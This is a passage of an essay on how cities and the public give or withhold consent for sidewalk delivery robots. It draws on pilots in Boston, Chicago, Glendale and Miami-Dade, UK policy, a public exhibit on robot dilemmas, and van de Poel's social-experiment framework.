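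Boston consulted the public the most. City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* describes meetings with groups including the city's Commission for Persons with Disabilities and WalkMassachusetts. At three public libraries, children moved among real robots and then advised the city, partly through drawings, on how the robots should communicate. A robot company helped run these workshops, and spending time with friendly robots may have made the children less critical. But the city consulted people before allowing the robots on its streets, and its conditions are cautious. Robots shouldn't go much faster than 5 miles an hour or weigh more than 150 pounds, and a trial should start with no more than 12 of them. They should stay off the streets between midnight and 5 a.m. and during parades.

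Chicago's council approved its delivery robot pilot in September 2022 with 48 votes in favour, according to Chicago City Council's *Ordinance O2022-2365* (2022). That is about as clear as public permission gets, but the council voted before most residents had met a delivery robot. Coco, the first of the current operators, got its licence only in November 2024. The pilot expires in May 2027 unless the council extends it or ends it sooner, as CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reports.

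When Coco and its rival Serve wanted to expand across all of Chicago's 1st Ward, the local alderman held an online meeting and ran a survey before refusing (Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026)). The Chicago Sun-Times reports that 83.7% of the people who answered strongly disagreed with the expansion. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share in the ward may be lower. The alderman let the existing robots stay, so the residents limited the service but didn't withdraw permission for it.

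The fleet is still growing elsewhere in Chicago. Serve started deliveries in the 6th Ward in December 2026, in an area with more than 48,000 residents, and plans to enter five more neighbourhoods next year, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. A pedestrian's protection therefore depends partly on which ward she is walking through. When wards refuse robots one at a time, the robots also end up in the places where residents are least organised.

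Glendale gave permission after the robots had arrived. In September 2026, the council adopted a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each, over the objections of the mayor and one other member. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that the city will be able to cancel the agreements for convenience with 30 days' notice. This is one of the closest things a city has to withdrawing consent, because the city doesn't have to prove that the operator did anything wrong.

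Miami-Dade shows how public permission can fail because of the cost of enforcement. The proposed rules would have limited delivery robots to 8 miles an hour on pavements and 6 in crowded areas, and required them to yield to pedestrians and keep off wheelchair ramps. WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026) reports that robots could have stood idle for at most 30 minutes. Operators would have needed a permit, a contact available around the clock and live supervision of every robot, according to Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026). Enforcing the rules would have required two inspectors and a clerk, at $251,773 a year.

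The county's code bars rules that cost more than the fees they bring in, and on 2 December Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reported that the plan had stalled. If the county had 250 robots, an annual fee of about $1,000 each would have covered the staff. The robots still operate under Florida law, which requires $100,000 of insurance but does not cover much of what the county wanted to regulate.

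An operator in Miami-Dade benefits from the county's failure to decide, while an operator in Chicago has to win another vote because the pilot expires automatically. An expiry date prevents officials' inaction from counting as permission, though pedestrians still aren't asked individually.

Moe and Andrews report that Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes. They would prefer cities to use the tools they already have, and they cite Los Angeles, which limits the robots' speed and weight and makes operators share data. A ban spares a city the problem of getting consent, but it also takes the service away from people who may need it, such as those who can't leave home.

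### Britain's uncertain permission

In Britain it is hard to say who, if anyone, has agreed on the pedestrian's behalf. On 21 May 2026 a minister said that the national government had not approved any pavement robots (Parallel Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026). In July, the same minister said that the robots operate "in partnership with the relevant local authority". Both statements can be true, since a council can cooperate with a company without national approval. But the charity Living Streets says in *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* that some robots run without the council's consent either. And if Hendy is right about motor vehicles, a council's cooperation may not be enough to make the robots lawful.

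The charity Living Streets wants a ban on delivery robots and cites a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said the robots shouldn't be on pavements. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) notes that the charity gave neither the sample size nor the dates. The government plans to run official trials under a new law, the Regulating for Growth Bill, and says local leaders will decide whether to have one. It has promised a detailed public consultation before any permanent rules. Holding the trials first matters because by the time the public answers, the robots may have been on the pavement for months and the companies will have invested in staying there.

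### Workshops, standards and an exhibit

Others have tried to work out what the terms should be, though they have no power to impose them. On 25 September 2025, the robotics hub MassRobotics hosted a workshop in Boston for people from government, industry, healthcare, urban planning and standards bodies. Its summary describes the public as "non-consenting" and concludes that robots must adapt to bystanders, not the other way round. It recommends that cities register and identify robots, collect standard incident reports supported by limited "black box" data, and vary operating rules by place, time and crowding.

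These are sensible terms, and cities could adopt most of them now. But the participants were mainly people who build, buy and regulate robots. The organisers invited accessibility advocates and the general public to comment afterwards, which lets them object to a draft but gives them much less influence over its contents.

ISO 4448, the international standard for pavement robots, is often mentioned but still unfinished. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part, is a technical report, a type of document that gives an overview but doesn't set requirements. ISO lists Part 3, on how a robot should anticipate risks at middle distance, as still under development, and the Serbian standards institute's entry for the project shows that it reached its current early stage only on 4 May 2026. The overview costs 135 Swiss francs, so pedestrians have to pay to read what experts have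 proposed for their pavements.

At an exhibit in Karlsruhe, Germany, members of the public got to decide for the robot. Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, put up four posters in a busy public space during a five-day event. Each poster described a dilemma with two options:

- A child runs into the road. The robot can stop the child or alert the parents.
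- An elderly woman is struggling to find change while a queue builds up behind her. The robot can help her pay or ask other customers to help.
- Two children start fighting at school. The robot can separate them or call a teacher.
- A young woman and an elderly man both need urgent care in a pandemic. The robot can choose who goes first or wait for a doctor.

Visitors left 65 notes about what might follow from their choices. Many wanted the robot to stop the child in the road immediately. They were much more hesitant about the school fight, and suggested that the robot watch, give a warning or fetch an adult. Several thought a robot should never choose between patients. These answers fit the earlier conclusion that a clear danger can justify touching a child without anyone's permission. Visitors seem to have added the condition that the robot must be able to judge the situation competently,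 since a robot can recognise a child in traffic more reliably than it can tell a fight from a game.

The exhibit can't show how many people held each view, because visitors used the colour-coded notes too inconsistently for Mital and colleagues to count the choices. The researchers also collected no information about who took part, and no visitor had a real robot reaching for their own child. An exhibit like this is a good way to find considerations that engineers have missed, but an operator couldn't cite 65 notes as the public's permission.

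### New technology as a social experiment

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a way to judge arrangements like Chicago's pilot in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). Because some effects of a technology appear only once it is in use, van de Poel treats introducing it as an experiment on society. He lists 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment, adapted from the ethics of medical research.

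A medical researcher would normally need each subject's informed consent. That works badly for a technology that affects everyone on a street, because nobody can fully describe risks that are still unknown and a single refusal could stop the experiment for everybody. Van de Poel replaces individual consent with several conditions that together are meant to do its job:

- The people affected are informed.
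- A democratically legitimate body approves the experiment.
- The people affected can influence how it is set up, monitored, changed and stopped.
- They can withdraw from it.

Others among the 16 limit the harm. Experimenters should contain risks, scale up gradually, and be able and willing to stop. They should give vulnerable people extra protection, distribute hazards and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

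As written, Boston's plan meets many of these conditions. It starts with 12 robots, increases the number only if the trial goes safely, and sets out what the city wants to learn, including how the robots affect disabled people, older adults and children. Chicago also presented its pilot as a way to find out how robots would fit into pavement traffic, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. But a city will learn little from its pilot if it doesn't measure the results, such as how often robots block wheelchair users.

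Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. Hoodline reports that Chicago customers can opt out of robot delivery in the app. Passers-by have no such setting and could withdraw only by avoiding the street, so Hume's objection about the man on the ship applies. Cities can offer partial substitutes, such as keeping robots off some streets or away from schools at certain hours, as Miami-Dade's plan would have done. These limits help a parent on the school run more than someone who lives on a robot route.

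Democratic approval therefore has to count for more than it does on van de Poel's list, where it is one of several conditions. A council's vote may be a reasonable way to decide whether to run the trial, but it can't make up for the fact that a person the trial keeps obstructing has no way to withdraw from it.

### What a majority can permit

The basic objection to public permission is that a person can waive only her own claims. Suppose 950 of a town's 1,000 residents vote to let robots wait on dropped kerbs. At most, those 950 have waived their own claims against being blocked. A wheelchair user who needs the kerbs and voted no still has her claim.

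Defenders of public permission reply that people have always governed streets collectively. Nobody asked each pedestrian to approve buses, cyclists or café tables, and a street could have none of them if every resident had a veto. A person who hates cyclists isn't wronged when one rides past, because she never had a right to a street without bicycles.

I think both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different claims.

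A council has authority over shared space, so it can decide some of the claims people have there. If it allows robots on the pavement, a pedestrian who dislikes them isn't wronged merely because one passes at a normal distance. The council's authority makes this permissible whether or not she consents. But the council doesn't have the same authority over her body, so a vote to allow robots doesn't permit a robot to take hold of her arm.

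Being blocked by a robot falls in between. A council can surely make people wait a few seconds for a robot, as it makes them wait at traffic lights. But if its rules regularly leave wheelchair users without a route, it takes away something they need to use the street at all. American law already removes part of this decision from local majorities, because the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to pavements whatever the council decides.

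A vote against robots can burden a minority too. On 1 October 2026, the Minneapolis city council voted 7–6 to require a human in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. Supporters wanted to protect safety and thousands of drivers' jobs. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rule, citing disabled people who testified that human drivers cancelled their rides because of a wheelchair or a service animal (CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). On 15 October, supporters failed to get the nine votes they needed to override the veto (FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*). A wheelchair user might reasonably want driverless taxis on the road but no delivery robots on the dropped kerb, so a council can't protect disabled people just by supporting or opposing all robots.

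The history of the car also weakens the appeal to tradition. Moe and Andrews note that early motorists drove without stop signs, lane lines, licences or posted speed limits, and that working out the rules took decades. Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes how American motoring interests popularised the idea of "jaywalking" in the 1920s, so that people who crossed the street where they liked came to be seen as offenders. The rules that followed were public decisions, but people on foot lost most of the roadway, which many of them had used long before there were cars.

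Cities can improve how they permit robots while the fleets are still small. Before renewing a pilot, a council could require the operator to publish separate figures on delays and blockages affecting wheelchair users. The council could also be required to answer its disability commission's objections in writing. Wheelchair users would still have no veto over robots, but the council would have to explain to them why they should put up with what it had permitted.
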